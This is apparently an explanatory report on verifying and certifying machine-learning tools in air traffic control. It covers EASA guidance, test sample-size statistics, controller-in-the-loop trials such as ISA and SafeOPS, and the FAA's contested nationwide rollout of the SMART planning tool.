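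Labels need their own checks because the model is scored against them as if they were correct. Suppose labellers overlook 2% of vehicles in fog and the model overlooks the same ones. The test will count these misses as correct and could show a miss rate of zero. A position log from each vehicle would let the tester check the labels without relying on what anyone saw.

The developer then divides the data into three sets, using the training set to adjust the model, the validation set to choose between versions, and the test set to measure the final version's performance. For safety-related uses, EASA wants no item in the test set to appear in either of the others. Splitting video frame by frame can meet this condition and still defeat its purpose, because two frames a tenth of a second apart are almost identical. Dividing the data by day or by event is safer.

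The developer records how the model's errors change during training and shows that repeating the training gives a similar model. EASA does not accept models that keep learning in service. Many suppliers will start from a ready-made image model and retrain it on airport pictures. They have to compare the model's original purpose and conditions with the new ones, and deactivate any functions the detector does not use.

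Testers verify the model on the test set and also look for weaknesses that the set does not reveal. To check stability, they make small changes to the input, such as adding sensor noise, and confirm that the output does not change without good reason. To check robustness, they use pictures with fog or snow, pictures from outside the domain, and pictures designed to mislead the model. Mathematical proof can help, but EASA considers current methods limited to local evaluations. For example, a proof might show that no brightness change of up to 2% can hide the truck in one particular picture, but it would not cover the next picture.

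The developer also has to limit the generalisation gap, the difference between the error rate during development and the one in operation. One classic result from learning theory limits it to

gap < √[(*d* ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) ÷ *n*]

where *n* is the number of training examples, *d* measures the complexity of the family of models, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. Take *d* as one million, *n* as ten million pictures and *δ* as 5%. The formula then guarantees only that the gap is below about 55 percentage points. Reducing that to one point would take roughly 120 billion pictures. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for neural networks, and accepts limits based on a large separate test set in the meantime.

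MLEAP also worked on generalisation and robustness. EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper before the project's final report, and left its methods for both properties to be refined using MLEAP's results. The research therefore does not give buyers a ready-made pass threshold for either property.

Implementation turns the trained model into software that runs on the airport's equipment. The supplier may store the model's numbers with less precision so that a small computer on the mast can keep up with the video. The lost precision can lower the model's score for a faint, distant truck below the detection threshold. The supplier must repeat the tests on the converted model, ideally on the final hardware. EASA notes that graphics processors, which often run such models, still need specific guidance.

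The last step, which EASA calls verification of verification, checks whether the earlier checks were complete. Reviewers confirm that the test data cover the domain and that someone has justified every discrepancy. EASA wants performance results for every pair of conditions, but the 960 cells contain only 194 pairs, and as few as 48 well-chosen pictures can include all of them. A model could therefore pass in fog at night, and with people in fog, without ever being tested on a person in fog at night. The buyer should ask for separate results for combinations that are both plausible and dangerous.

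### How rigour scales with possible harm

Air traffic providers give software an assurance level from 1 (most demanding) to 4 (least demanding), according to the harm its failure could cause. These levels are separate from EASA's AI levels, and even a system at AI Level 1A that only displays information can be safety-critical. EASA leaves some objectives to the applicant's discretion at lower assurance levels, but at higher levels it wants someone independent to check that the developer has met certain objectives.

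EASA also limits where it will initially accept machine learning. The draft SAE International and EUROCAE standard, ARP6983/ED-324, has a different limit.

| Software assurance level for air traffic | EASA Issue 2, learning from labelled data | EASA Issue 2, learning from unlabelled data | Draft ED-324, learning from labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
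| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A supplier could therefore follow the draft standard at level 2 and still be outside what Issue 2 allows. If the safety assessment puts the runway detector at level 2, the simplest solution may be to change its role. Radar and conventional software could meet the safety requirement, and the cameras would be an extra aid whose failure would do less harm.

Issue 2 also rules out lowering the assurance level of anything inside the machine-learning component. Proposed Issue 3 would relax this. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could have its level reduced by one, subject to a minimum level and a decision by an EASA board. No reduction would be allowed where failure could be catastrophic. This is reasonable, since a tower with no surveillance may be safer with an imperfect detector. But the applicant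 should have to subtract from the claimed benefit any harm caused by controllers looking out of the window less, which a comparison of the detector's results with an empty display would leave out.

Proposed Issue 3 adds symbolic AI, Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Proposed Issue 3 also opens a cautious route for off-the-shelf models, including large language models, and lets applicants collect evidence while a system runs without affecting traffic.

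### Rules and standards in preparation

EASA began formal rulemaking in November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, first for the aviation areas that the AI Act singles out and potentially for others later. The notice covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). It applies to learning from labelled and unlabelled data at Levels 1 and 2 (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). The specifications would adjust rigour to the effect on safety, limit criticality at first, and exclude models that adapt in service (Halldale, *Navigating the Runway*). They largely follow the cautious approach of Issue 2.

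EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to apply these general specifications to each part of aviation. The second notice matters more to an airport than the first, because EASA's terms of reference list the rules on air traffic services, ground equipment, controller licensing and aerodromes for amendment. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* listed no such proposal through April 2026. In September, EASA described its recent AI work to Asia-Pacific authorities without mentioning one. A buyer therefore has to agree with the national authority on which version of the guidance applies, and write that into the contract.

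ED-324 is meant to add more engineering detail for aircraft and air traffic systems. Its first issue covers only models that learn from labelled data and stay fixed afterwards, and it leaves out human factors and information security. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. SAE International and EUROCAE then aimed to publish in June 2026, and EUROCAE lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 30 June. The group's reports on human factors and security are planned for the end of 2026, and one with supporting information for mid-2027 (EUROCAE). A supplier that promises to comply should name the exact draft or edition.

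The US FAA issued a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in use. It favours relying on industry standards and introducing AI gradually, starting where the risk is low. The roadmap contains no test that a runway detector could pass or fail, so for now an American buyer has to build the detailed assurance case from other sources.

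### Turning the evidence into an argument

A developer can complete every item on a checklist without showing why the results make the runway safer. Under AMLAS, a method from the University of York, the developer builds a structured safety argument that states the evidence and assumptions behind each claim. Its six stages are applied here to the runway detector, with illustrative claims.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
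|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The safety assessment defines the model's task | Hazard analysis and system design | The tower also uses the detector for a crossing outside its view |
| Requirements | A miss rate below 1% in each condition is good enough | Calculation from the system's safety target | The calculation assumes that controllers catch misses in fog |
| Data | The pictures represent this airport | Counts for each cell and an audit of labels | No pictures show snowploughs |
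| Learning | The developer chose the model soundly | Training and validation records | The developer chose it by its test results |
| Verification | The model meets the requirement on new data | Results from the test set | Many pictures show the same event |
| Deployment | It performs equally well once installed | Tests with the airport's cameras and computers | The converted model loses distant trucks |

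The last column makes defects in the argument easier to find. The argument's author has usually spent months trying to make it succeed, so the buyer should pay someone else to look for them. AMLAS and EASA's process overlap heavily, so most of the evidence can be used for both.

### How many test cases are enough

The simplest test allows no misses. If the detector misses a share *p* of cases, its chance of getting *n* independent cases right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below *p*, that chance must be 5% or less, which gives

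*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed if one miss is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

A detector with a miss rate of exactly 1% would pass the first test by luck about one time in 20. Good products can also fail the test. A detector that misses only 0.5% of cases, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of catching all 299. A detector needs a true miss rate of about 0.035% to have a 90% chance of passing.

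This tempts suppliers to adjust the model and try again. If a detector that misses 1% takes ten such tests, each with fresh cases, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one. EASA warns that going back to change the data or training may invalidate the test set, so the developer may need a new one. The buyer should also limit the number of attempts and ask for every result. Allowing one or two misses in a larger test, agreed in advance, is fairer to a good supplier than allowing repeats.

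The cases must also be independent. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second contains 300 images, but if they all show the same truck, they amount to little more than one case.

Real conflicts are too rare to provide enough cases. The airport in the earlier example, with 1,000 movements a day, has fewer than four conflicts a year. Collecting 299 would take about 82 years, and collecting 2,995 would take about 820 years.

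The occupancy detector can be tested faster because the tests do not require conflicts, only objects on a runway. Every landing and take-off provides one, so collecting 2,995 cases takes three days. Detecting them all would show that the detector rarely misses an airliner in the weather of those three days, but not how well it detects a dark truck in fog. Even a longer test may include too few rare cases. If the detector misses nothing in 2,995 tests but only 30 of them are in fog, its miss rate in fog could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence.

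The buyer should therefore specify the number of cases for each important condition. Ten conditions with 299 cases each make 2,990 cases, which gives 95% confidence in each result taken alone. For 95% confidence that all ten results are true, a cautious calculation needs 528 cases for each condition, or 5,280 in all.

A detector that always shows "occupied" would pass every test on an occupied runway, so testers also need to try it on empty ones. This part is easy, because a month of traffic (about 30,000 movements) without a false alert would show that the false-alert rate is below one per 10,000 movements.

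### Staged and simulated cases

Staged tests can supply some of the rare cases. An airport can close a runway at night and send trucks across it with their lights off while the real cameras run. At 20 runs a night, 299 runs take 15 nights and 2,995 take 150. But the runs reuse the same few trucks, drivers and crossing points, so even a large number of them covers limited variety. An airport also cannot schedule fog or safely test with a person in front of a landing aircraft.

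A simulator can produce thousands of images of any of these scenes, but they may lack the features that make a real scene difficult, such as dirt on the lens or glare from wet concrete. A developer can improve a model's performance on simulated images without improving it on real ones. EASA prefers real test data, with synthetic data added where appropriate.

Testers can check a simulator by rebuilding each staged run in it and comparing the results run by run, as well as on average. If the detector misses six trucks in 300 real runs and six different trucks in the simulated copies, the totals match, but the simulator would be a poor guide to which trucks the detector will miss next.

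Even if the detector finds the truck in all 299 real runs and all 299 simulated copies, at 95% confidence it could still succeed in the simulator and fail on the runway in almost 1% of cases. A further 100,000 simulated successes would not reduce that figure. Proving a miss rate of 0.1% this way would therefore require thousands of real comparisons, which simulation was meant to avoid.

Simulation is well suited to finding weaknesses. If the detector misses grey trucks at dusk in the simulator, testers can stage that case with a real truck. A miss confirmed this way is useful even if the other simulated scenes are unrealistic.

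### Whether a human check can justify weaker evidence

Suppliers may argue that the model needs less assurance because a controller checks its output. This appears to reduce the testing required. Suppose the detector misses fewer than 1% of objects and controllers catch at least 90% of those it misses, so that together they miss fewer than 0.1%. If no test case fails, showing the first rate takes 299 cases and showing the second takes 29, compared with 2,995 for a detector that has to reach 0.1% alone.

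The calculation is valid only if the 90% applies to objects the detector has missed. Those are often the hardest for people to see, as in this invented case.

| Condition | Share of cases | Missed by the detector | Share of those the controller catches | Missed by both, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.2% | 95% | 0.009% |
| Fog | 10% | 8.2% | 10% | 0.738% |
| All | 100% | 1% | 25% | 0.747% |

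If controllers spot objects at these rates whether or not the detector has missed them, they spot 86.5% on average. A supplier who multiplied the two average miss rates would expect detector and controller together to miss 0.135% of objects. The true figure is more than five times as high, because both miss more objects in fog. It would be higher still if a reliable display led controllers to look out of the window less often.

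Under EASA's principle, a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This principle is better suited to tasks without time pressure. For example, it could apply to a program that proposes labels for training pictures if a person checks every label against the vehicle's position log.

When the developer cannot fully explain or verify the model, EASA suggests monitoring its output and falling back on a conventional system. The safety assessment must cover these protections too, and they cannot make up for gaps in it. For the runway detector, a radar-based check would be stronger than a second camera, since fog affects both cameras. Testers should still compare the detector's misses with the radar check's, case by case, to find out whether they fail together.

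A controller's check can count as evidence in the safety case for conditions where trials have measured how well it works when the detector fails unexpectedly and the controller is busy. The check should not count when fog is too thick for the controller to see the runway.

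## Testing the system together with its operators

Controllers may perform worse with a tool than without it, even if the tool passes all its own tests and the controllers are excellent on their own. Suppose a runway tool proposes the right action in 950 of 1,000 conflicts, while unaided controllers choose correctly in 960. Suppose also that controllers using the tool act correctly on 98% of its right proposals and catch 40% of its wrong ones in time. They then handle 931 + 20 = 951 conflicts correctly, nine fewer than without the tool. To break even, they would have to catch 29 of the 50 wrong proposals (58%) in time.

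The 98% and the 40% both depend on how the tool and the controllers interact, so testing each separately would reveal neither figure. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues make the general point in *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation* that "safety is not an intrinsic property of an AI-based system." They add that fault trees, which engineers use to combine the failures of separate components, model human performance poorly because they cannot properly represent dependencies and changes over time.

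### Four ways to test the pair

| Method | Example for the runway tool | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk review | Controllers and engineers talk through a failure step by step | Overlooked hazards and unclear duties | How often people would miss the failure |
| Part-task trial | Controllers judge 200 recorded alerts on the real display | Misread symbols, and response times when attentive | Whether they would look at the display when busy |
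| Full simulation | Controllers run a simulated tower with the tool | Decisions, timing and traffic outcomes under pressure | Habits that take months to form |
| Shadow mode | The tool runs on live data and nobody acts on its output | Error rates in real traffic and weather | How controllers would respond to it |

Part-task trials tend to overstate how well the system and its operator perform together because they leave out the operator's competing tasks. Full simulation includes those tasks, but participants know they are being watched and may expect something to go wrong.

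Predictions are easier to score in shadow mode, where they don't influence controllers, than in live use. Suppose software predicts that an arriving aircraft will abandon its landing. In shadow mode, the tester can check the prediction against whether the aircraft lands or goes around. Once the tool is live, the controller may order a go-around because of the prediction, and then nobody can tell whether the aircraft would have landed safely.

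### Pairing technology with human readiness

Engineers often describe a project's maturity by its technology readiness level, on a nine-step scale that NASA developed. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society has added a matching human readiness scale, which measures how ready a technology is for its intended users. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) combines the two scales in a framework from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR). The middle and upper steps matter most to a buyer.

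| Level | Technology readiness | Human readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Components work in a laboratory | Designers have tested parts of the task and compared alternatives |
| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | Evaluators have tested prototypes in realistic part-task simulations |
| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | The full design works in a high-fidelity simulator or real setting |
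| 7 | A prototype works in the operational environment | Representative users have tested the full design there |
| 8 | The finished system has qualified | The finished design has passed tests in real operations |

The two levels should rise together. If a detector reached level 7 while its display was still at level 4, the detector would be ready for the tower before anyone knew whether controllers could use it.

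The assessment starts by fixing the degree of automation, the two readiness levels, the areas of performance to assess and the regulator's objectives. Assessors then follow a seven-step cycle:

1. Set the scope and the criteria for acceptable performance.
2. Describe the whole operation, including people and procedures.
3. List what can vary, from a pilot's reaction time to a sudden breakdown.
4. Build critical scenarios from these variations.
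5. Assess each area of performance in those scenarios.
6. Judge the results together.
7. Improve the assessment where it is too uncertain.

Assessors rate the design as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable in each of ten areas, including safety, resilience, human factors, liability and efficiency. They give an area more than one rating if the evidence is too uncertain to choose one. They send the design back if any area is clearly unacceptable, or if too many are only tolerable without enough benefit elsewhere. If the uncertainty prevents a verdict, the assessors gather better evidence or the designers rework the system.

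### The sequencing aid at Alicante

Stroeve and colleagues applied the framework to the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), the single-runway tower assistant whose one-line explanations Kirwan described. ISA proposes the order in which arrivals and departures use the runway at Alicante in Spain. A trained model predicts when each arrival will land, and conventional optimisation software works out the order. If an arrival is approaching too fast, ISA may move it ahead of a waiting departure on the controller's electronic flight strips. The change blinks for ten seconds. The controller accepts it by following the new order, or rejects it by clearing the departure anyway. If the controller does nothing, the new order stays on the display.

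One critical scenario follows from that last rule. ISA predicts that an arrival will be late and moves a departure ahead of it while something near the runway distracts the controller. The controller misses the blinking, hesitates over the changed strips, then clears the departure late. By then the arrival is close and has to go around. In a second scenario, the controller rejects ISA's proposal, which may cause a go-around if the proposal was right but keeps traffic moving if it was wrong. A tester who counts only accepted proposals would therefore learn little about safety.

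Seven people spent a day reviewing possible failures. They thought that if ISA failed to detect a fast arrival, safety would not be affected, because the controller would reorder the traffic, perhaps a little late. They worried more about false alerts. The controllers ended the day confident that they could compensate for ISA's failures. But in the experiment where a simple highlighting aid failed once, many people missed the conflict it had failed to highlight, so the group's confidence about misses needed testing.

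In spring 2025, eight tower controllers with 3 to 17 years' experience each worked with ISA in a full-scope training simulator, at up to 40 movements an hour. In interviews afterwards, they praised ISA as an additional safety net, but some found it too cautious and wanted changes in the sequence to stand out more. These are opinions, and the trial did not test whether controllers would detect a wrong sequence. ISA's prediction model had also been trained on about 1,000 hours of simulated Alicante traffic, so it was likely to perform best in a simulator.

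Between the first and final prototypes, Stroeve and colleagues removed "unacceptable" from the possible safety ratings, though they call the ratings illustrative. This is hard to justify, because they also list undetected sequencing errors as an uncertain factor that could contribute to a runway incursion. Under the framework's rule, that uncertainty should have kept "unacceptable" among the possible ratings.

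Their overall verdict was more cautious. ISA had completed level 5 on both scales but not level 6, so it went back to its designers. The recommended changes included adding a certainty indicator, developing a prediction model with real traffic data, and having controllers occasionally work without ISA to preserve their skills.

Stroeve and colleagues also recommended putting wrong sequences into future simulations. This would add little to the effort of the simulation, which they estimate at up to 720 person-days (eight people for 90 days), compared with 75 person-days for the other six methods together. The framework still needs an independent test, because its developers had close access to the project that built ISA and have not compared its results with those of other assessment methods.

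### What other trials measured

SafeOPS, a European project led by the Technical University of Munich, studied a tool that predicts go-arounds. A go-around can bring an arrival close to an aircraft that has just taken off, so an early warning might let the controller hold the departure. *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2023) used data on 227,044 approaches to Munich, of which 646 ended in a go-around.

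| Distance from runway | Go-arounds the model predicted | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 6 nautical miles | 8% (10 of 129) | 91% (10 of 11) |
| 4 nautical miles | 21% (27 of 129) | 87% (27 of 31) |
| 2 nautical miles | 34% (44 of 129) | 88% (44 of 50) |

The counts in brackets are inferred. They match the published percentages, and 129 is a fifth of 646, a common share to use as a test set. If they are right, the 91% is based on 11 predictions, and the true figure could be from about 59% to nearly 100%.

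Five controllers then took part in a simple simulation with one arrival, one departure and an imitation radar screen. The researchers wrote the predictions into the scenarios in advance, and measured separation, completed landings and the number of coordinating actions by the controller. According to SafeOPS's *Impact Evaluation of an Ai-driven Decision Support Tool*, true predictions improved safety if they came before the departure's take-off clearance, and reduced workload. False predictions reduced capacity and increased workload.

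The trial left out go-arounds that the tool fails to predict. Beller and colleagues assumed that controllers would handle these as they do today, but the research on complacency gives reason to doubt that. At 4 nautical miles the model misses nearly four in five go-arounds, so the trial omitted the most common case. Controllers also learn little when the tool predicts no go-around, since about 2.25 in 1,000 of those approaches still end in one, compared with about 2.85 in 1,000 of all approaches.

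CORDIS's *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows* reports that controllers said they would accept missed go-arounds if predictions carried 90% confidence. Partly for this reason, SafeOPS aimed for 90% precision while predicting only about 20% of go-arounds. Using a risk model, Abate and Beller estimated that excessive confidence in the tool was highly unlikely, but the simulation did not test this.

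Because so few runs with controllers were possible, *Subset Simulation Based Operational Risk Assessment of Procedures for Go-Around Handling* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2024) uses computer simulation to estimate the risk of the new procedures. Simulation can test a tactic in far more traffic situations than five controllers can, but somebody still has to supply the rate at which a busy controller would overlook the prediction.

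CODA, another European project, tested an assistant that proposes handing some en-route flights to AI when it predicts that the controller's workload will rise. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) describes a trial with four controllers and three traffic patterns. The trial combined physiological measurements, questionnaires and system logs, which makes it easier to separate performance from opinion. Conflicts fell during peak traffic, but mental workload did not change significantly, partly because controllers had to monitor the AI's flights. A CODA announcement still lists workload among the improvements. Bonelli also reports better situation awareness, which the project's scheme assesses by questionnaire. The reduction in conflicts justifies a larger trial, but four controllers are too few to support a safety claim.

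*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) examined how control should pass between controller and assistant, using three workshops with 13 outside participants, including eight expert controllers. In its three modes, the assistant only monitored, recommended a transfer and waited for approval, or took over a routine task unless the controller objected. The prototype allowed five seconds to object. Only two controllers attended the last workshop, and they called this much too short and preferred 10 or 15 seconds. They also wanted to be able to take a task back until the assistant had started it, and to see changes of mode several minutes ahead.

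Veyrié and colleagues state that they did not measure effects on performance. But if five seconds seems too short for routine tasks, that is another reason not to count a cancel button as protection against a wrong go-around.

Other projects offer less evidence about performance:

- TADA is developing an assistant for controllers who sequence arrivals around busy airports. By August 2025 it had completed one of three validation exercises, according to CORDIS's *Terminal Airspace Digital Assistant*. Controllers in its workshops wanted no more than decision support.
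- SafeTeam's en-route assistant forecasts traffic complexity for supervisors, who decide when to split or merge blocks of airspace. SafeTeam's *Human-machine collaboration in en-route operations* (2025) describes one validation exercise for the complexity measure and another for the tool. The UK CAA's review, SafeTeam's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025), found no display of uncertainty and asked for more study of automation bias. Some later changes may have addressed its comments.
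- Lanzi and colleagues name JARVIS among the continuing projects that ease controllers' decisions and reduce workload, but give no figures for the effect.

Supervisors may have an hour to act on a complexity forecast, so reaction time matters much less for them than it does in a tower. A trial of SafeTeam's assistant should therefore count the plans that leave a controller overloaded.

### A protocol for the first failure

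None of these published results shows how controllers respond when a tool they have come to trust first fails without warning. A buyer can test this in a simulator, with values adapted to the tool:

1. Recruit controllers who would use the tool, and give them the training planned for all staff. If it includes failures, choose a different one for the test. Ask participants not to discuss the session until everyone has finished.
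2. Assign them at random to work the same traffic with or without the tool.
3. Run six hours of traffic over three days, with 20 correct alerts, no wrong ones, and periods when the controller works two frequencies.
4. Introduce one unannounced failure at a time that varies between participants. A truck might enter the runway without an alert, or the tool might propose a go-around into a departing aircraft.
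5. Continue until the traffic is safe or the simulated aircraft has reached the danger.
6. Interview the controller, and only then use further failures for practice.

Six hours of testing cannot reproduce years of reliable service, and 20 alerts in that time are far more than a tower would normally have, so the result may be too favourable. Missing and wrong outputs also need to be tested on separate groups of participants, because experiencing a first failure changes how people check afterwards, as the life-support experiments found.

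Testers should record whether the controller detected the failure, the time from the first visible sign to the correct instruction, and how well the controller recovered. Measures of recovery include the closest distance between aircraft or vehicles and any mistakes with other traffic. Controllers who never notice the failure must stay in the results. If 14 of 20 controllers respond in an average of nine seconds and the other six do nothing, reporting only that average is badly misleading. The share of all 20 who gave the right instruction within the available time is more useful.

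The number of controllers limits what the test can prove:

| Controllers who missed the first failure | Observed miss rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 0–52% |
| 0 of 8 | 0% | 0–37% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0–17% |
| 6 of 20 | 30% | 12–54% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21–40% |

The first two rows match the numbers of controllers in the SafeOPS and ISA trials. Even if those trials had tested a first failure and every controller had caught it, they could not have ruled out a high miss rate.

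Repeating failures with the same people does not solve the problem. Suppose 20 controllers each face ten failures. Six miss their first failure, and the group misses only four of the remaining 180. The overall miss rate is 5%, but the rate for first failures is 30%.

The comparison group shows whether the tool made matters worse. If six of 20 controllers miss the truck with the tool and one of 20 without it, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 9% of the time. The difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold, but treating the result as evidence that the tool does no harm would be reckless.

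### Fixing the criteria before the trial

After months of preparation, everyone involved will want to read an unclear result favourably, so the buyer should write down the criteria first. Suppose the safety case assumes that controllers catch at least 90% of the tool's misses. As with the runway detector, showing this with 95% confidence takes 29 cases without an error, but for a first failure these have to be 29 different people. With 30 controllers per group, the criteria for the advising version of the runway tool could look like this:

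| Measure | Continue | Gather more evidence | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers who miss a conflict when the tool gives no alert | 0 of 30 | 1–6 | 7 or more |
| Controllers who follow a wrong go-around proposal | 0 of 30 | 1–6 | 7 or more |
| Responses to true alerts within 8 seconds | At least 95% | 90–95% | Below 90% |
| Traffic outcomes compared with working without the tool | No worse within an agreed margin | Too uncertain to tell | Clearly worse |

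In the first two rows, zero errors show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%, and seven or more show with the same confidence that it is above 10%. The test is hard to pass because even if only 2% of controllers would make the error, there is a 45% chance that at least one of the 30 will. One to six errors should therefore lead to a larger trial with new participants, under rules agreed beforehand. Until then, the safety case cannot rely on controllers to catch nine failures in ten.

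Controllers' objections should be grounds for revising a design, for example if they find an alert confusing, but good ratings should not outweigh poor detection. Gains in efficiency should not compensate for a failed safety criterion either, although the NLR framework allows trade-offs between areas that are tolerable. Some problems need a design change even when controllers detect them. For example, if a failure becomes visible only after it is too late to act, more training would not give controllers the time they need.

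A redesigned tool needs another first-failure test, with controllers who did not take part in the earlier one. Each test needs a group of 30 for each of the two kinds of failure, plus comparison groups, which is more controllers than many towers have. Buyers may need to recruit from several airports, and should use desk reviews and part-task trials to remove the obvious faults before committing participants to the full test.

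## Bringing the system into service and watching it afterwards

A tool that passes every simulator trial will still meet weather, traffic and faults in service that the trials didn't cover. The organisation running it has to decide where to use it first, under what conditions to stop using it, and what to record once it is in service. In autumn 2026 the FAA expanded the use of a planning tool called SMART from three airports to all 22 US en-route centres in 50 days, and the dispute over that decision has raised most of these questions publicly.

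### What SMART does

The FAA's SMART tool predicts where there will be more flights than the runways or airspace can take, then recommends changes to schedules and routes, mostly before departure. If thunderstorms are likely to block a busy route at 5 p.m., it might propose at noon that some flights go round them. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls the cloud-based tool a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

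According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), SMART is an enhancement within a larger system called Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), which will become the core technology of the FAA's national command centre. Staff now often have to search many screens and spreadsheets for weather and airport capacity. The FAA wants to put all this information on one platform so that planners can deal with some delays days, weeks or even months ahead.

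A bad recommendation from SMART can give a controller too much traffic, though it can't send a truck onto a runway. Suppose a controller can safely handle 15 aircraft in one block of airspace. SMART forecasts 14 there and recommends a route through it, but the forecast has left out five flights, so the controller gets 19. A forecast that is too high only causes delay. Planners usually have far longer to question a recommendation than a tower controller has to question an alert, so flow planning is a reasonable place to introduce advisory software.

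### From contract to nationwide use

The FAA chose the software company Air Space Intelligence on 22 June 2026. The 12-year contract for both systems is worth $875 million, according to Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026). Before the launch, an FAA adviser said the first demonstration would focus on en-route airspace at 24,000 feet and above, as Daleo reported.

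Limited use of the FAA's AI route tool began on 21 September with flights at Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. The centres at Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami followed, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026). On 10 November the FAA announced its extension to all 22 centres.

Lawmakers had understood that the FAA would evaluate the tool for 90 days before using it nationally. Counted from 21 September, that period would have ended on 20 December, but the FAA expanded the tool 40 days before then. The first stage also missed the summer thunderstorms and nearly all of the winter, both times when congestion is hardest to forecast and a forecast is most useful.

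### Who reviews a recommendation

*FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) describes the chain of review. FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington examine the data and send scheduling recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities that control the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act.

A bad recommendation therefore has to get past several people. If the specialists, the command centre and the local manager each caught 80% of bad recommendations independently, only 0.8% would get through. But reviewers who all look at the same forecast, like controllers who share a display, are not independent. The local manager can probably add the most, because they may know that a controller has gone home ill or that a radio is unreliable. A procedure could require each reviewer to check at least one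 source that SMART doesn't supply.

Review also takes time. If each step takes ten minutes, the recommendation is half an hour old when the local manager decides, and a storm moving at 50 km/h has travelled 25 km in that time. Each recommendation should therefore carry an expiry time, after which staff have to ask for a new one.

The FAA's description does not cover what happens after a local manager approves a change. A controller can turn an aircraft to keep it clear of another, but that does not stop later flights from arriving on the same route, so someone on the shift needs the authority to cancel the whole change at once.

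### What the first results measure

The FAA reported that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights since its launch, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each, according to Ryan's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026). The savings total about 30 hours and nearly 14,400 gallons. SMART helped reroute about 3.6 flights a day, a very small share of the more than 45,000 the FAA handles daily.

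Measuring the time saved also requires a comparison, because no flight can take both routes. If the FAA compared each flight's actual delay with the delay SMART had predicted, exaggerated predictions would make the tool appear to save more time.

The average covers only the flights that changed route. Suppose ten flights each save 10 minutes by moving into a neighbouring block of airspace, where 30 other flights each lose 4 minutes as a result. The ten flights save 100 minutes and the others lose 120, a net loss of 20 minutes, but a report on rerouted flights would show only the gain.

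The figures also do not cover recommendations that reviewers rejected, jams that SMART failed to predict, controllers' workload or safety. Even if none of the 180 reroutes caused a safety problem, the true rate could be as high as 1.7%, at 95% confidence.

The FAA could get a fairer comparison by choosing days at random on which staff plan without SMART, then comparing the delays of all flights. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold, the number of days needed in each group is roughly

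*n* = 16 × (*σ*/*Δ*)²

where *σ* is how much total delay varies from day to day (its standard deviation) and *Δ* is the improvement. If delay typically varies by 40% of its average and SMART cuts it by 10%, that means about 250 days with the tool and 250 without. Matching days with similar weather would shorten the trial. At 50 days, nobody could have known whether SMART reduces delay overall.

### The objections and the FAA's answers

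On the day SMART started, Don Beyer, whose congressional district includes Reagan National, called for the FAA to suspend it. He said he had learned that controllers had no part in designing the system and received no training before it was adopted (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA*, 2026). He wanted controllers' feedback and independently verified stress tests first. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that a conversation with the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, eased some of his worries. A week later he still signed a letter asking for a pause.

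Twenty-five lawmakers signed that letter, dated 9 October, which the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published. They had seen no safety evaluation, and several sources had told them that front-line staff heard of the launch only days ahead or not at all. They asked:

- whether an official had made a formal decision to put SMART into service, and who
- whether the FAA had completed and signed a Safety Risk Management Document, and whether it had skipped or shortened any review to meet the launch date
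- how accurate the models were, including in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages
- what training staff had received, and how much weight they should give the advice
- whether controllers and traffic specialists could override a recommendation that local leaders had accepted

They also asked whether the FAA classed SMART as high-impact AI under memorandum M-25-21, which lists traffic control systems as an example. If so, the memorandum's minimum practices applied, including an independent review of the impact assessment. The FAA would have a weak case for skipping these practices on the grounds that SMART only plans traffic, because the plan determines how many aircraft a controller has to keep apart.

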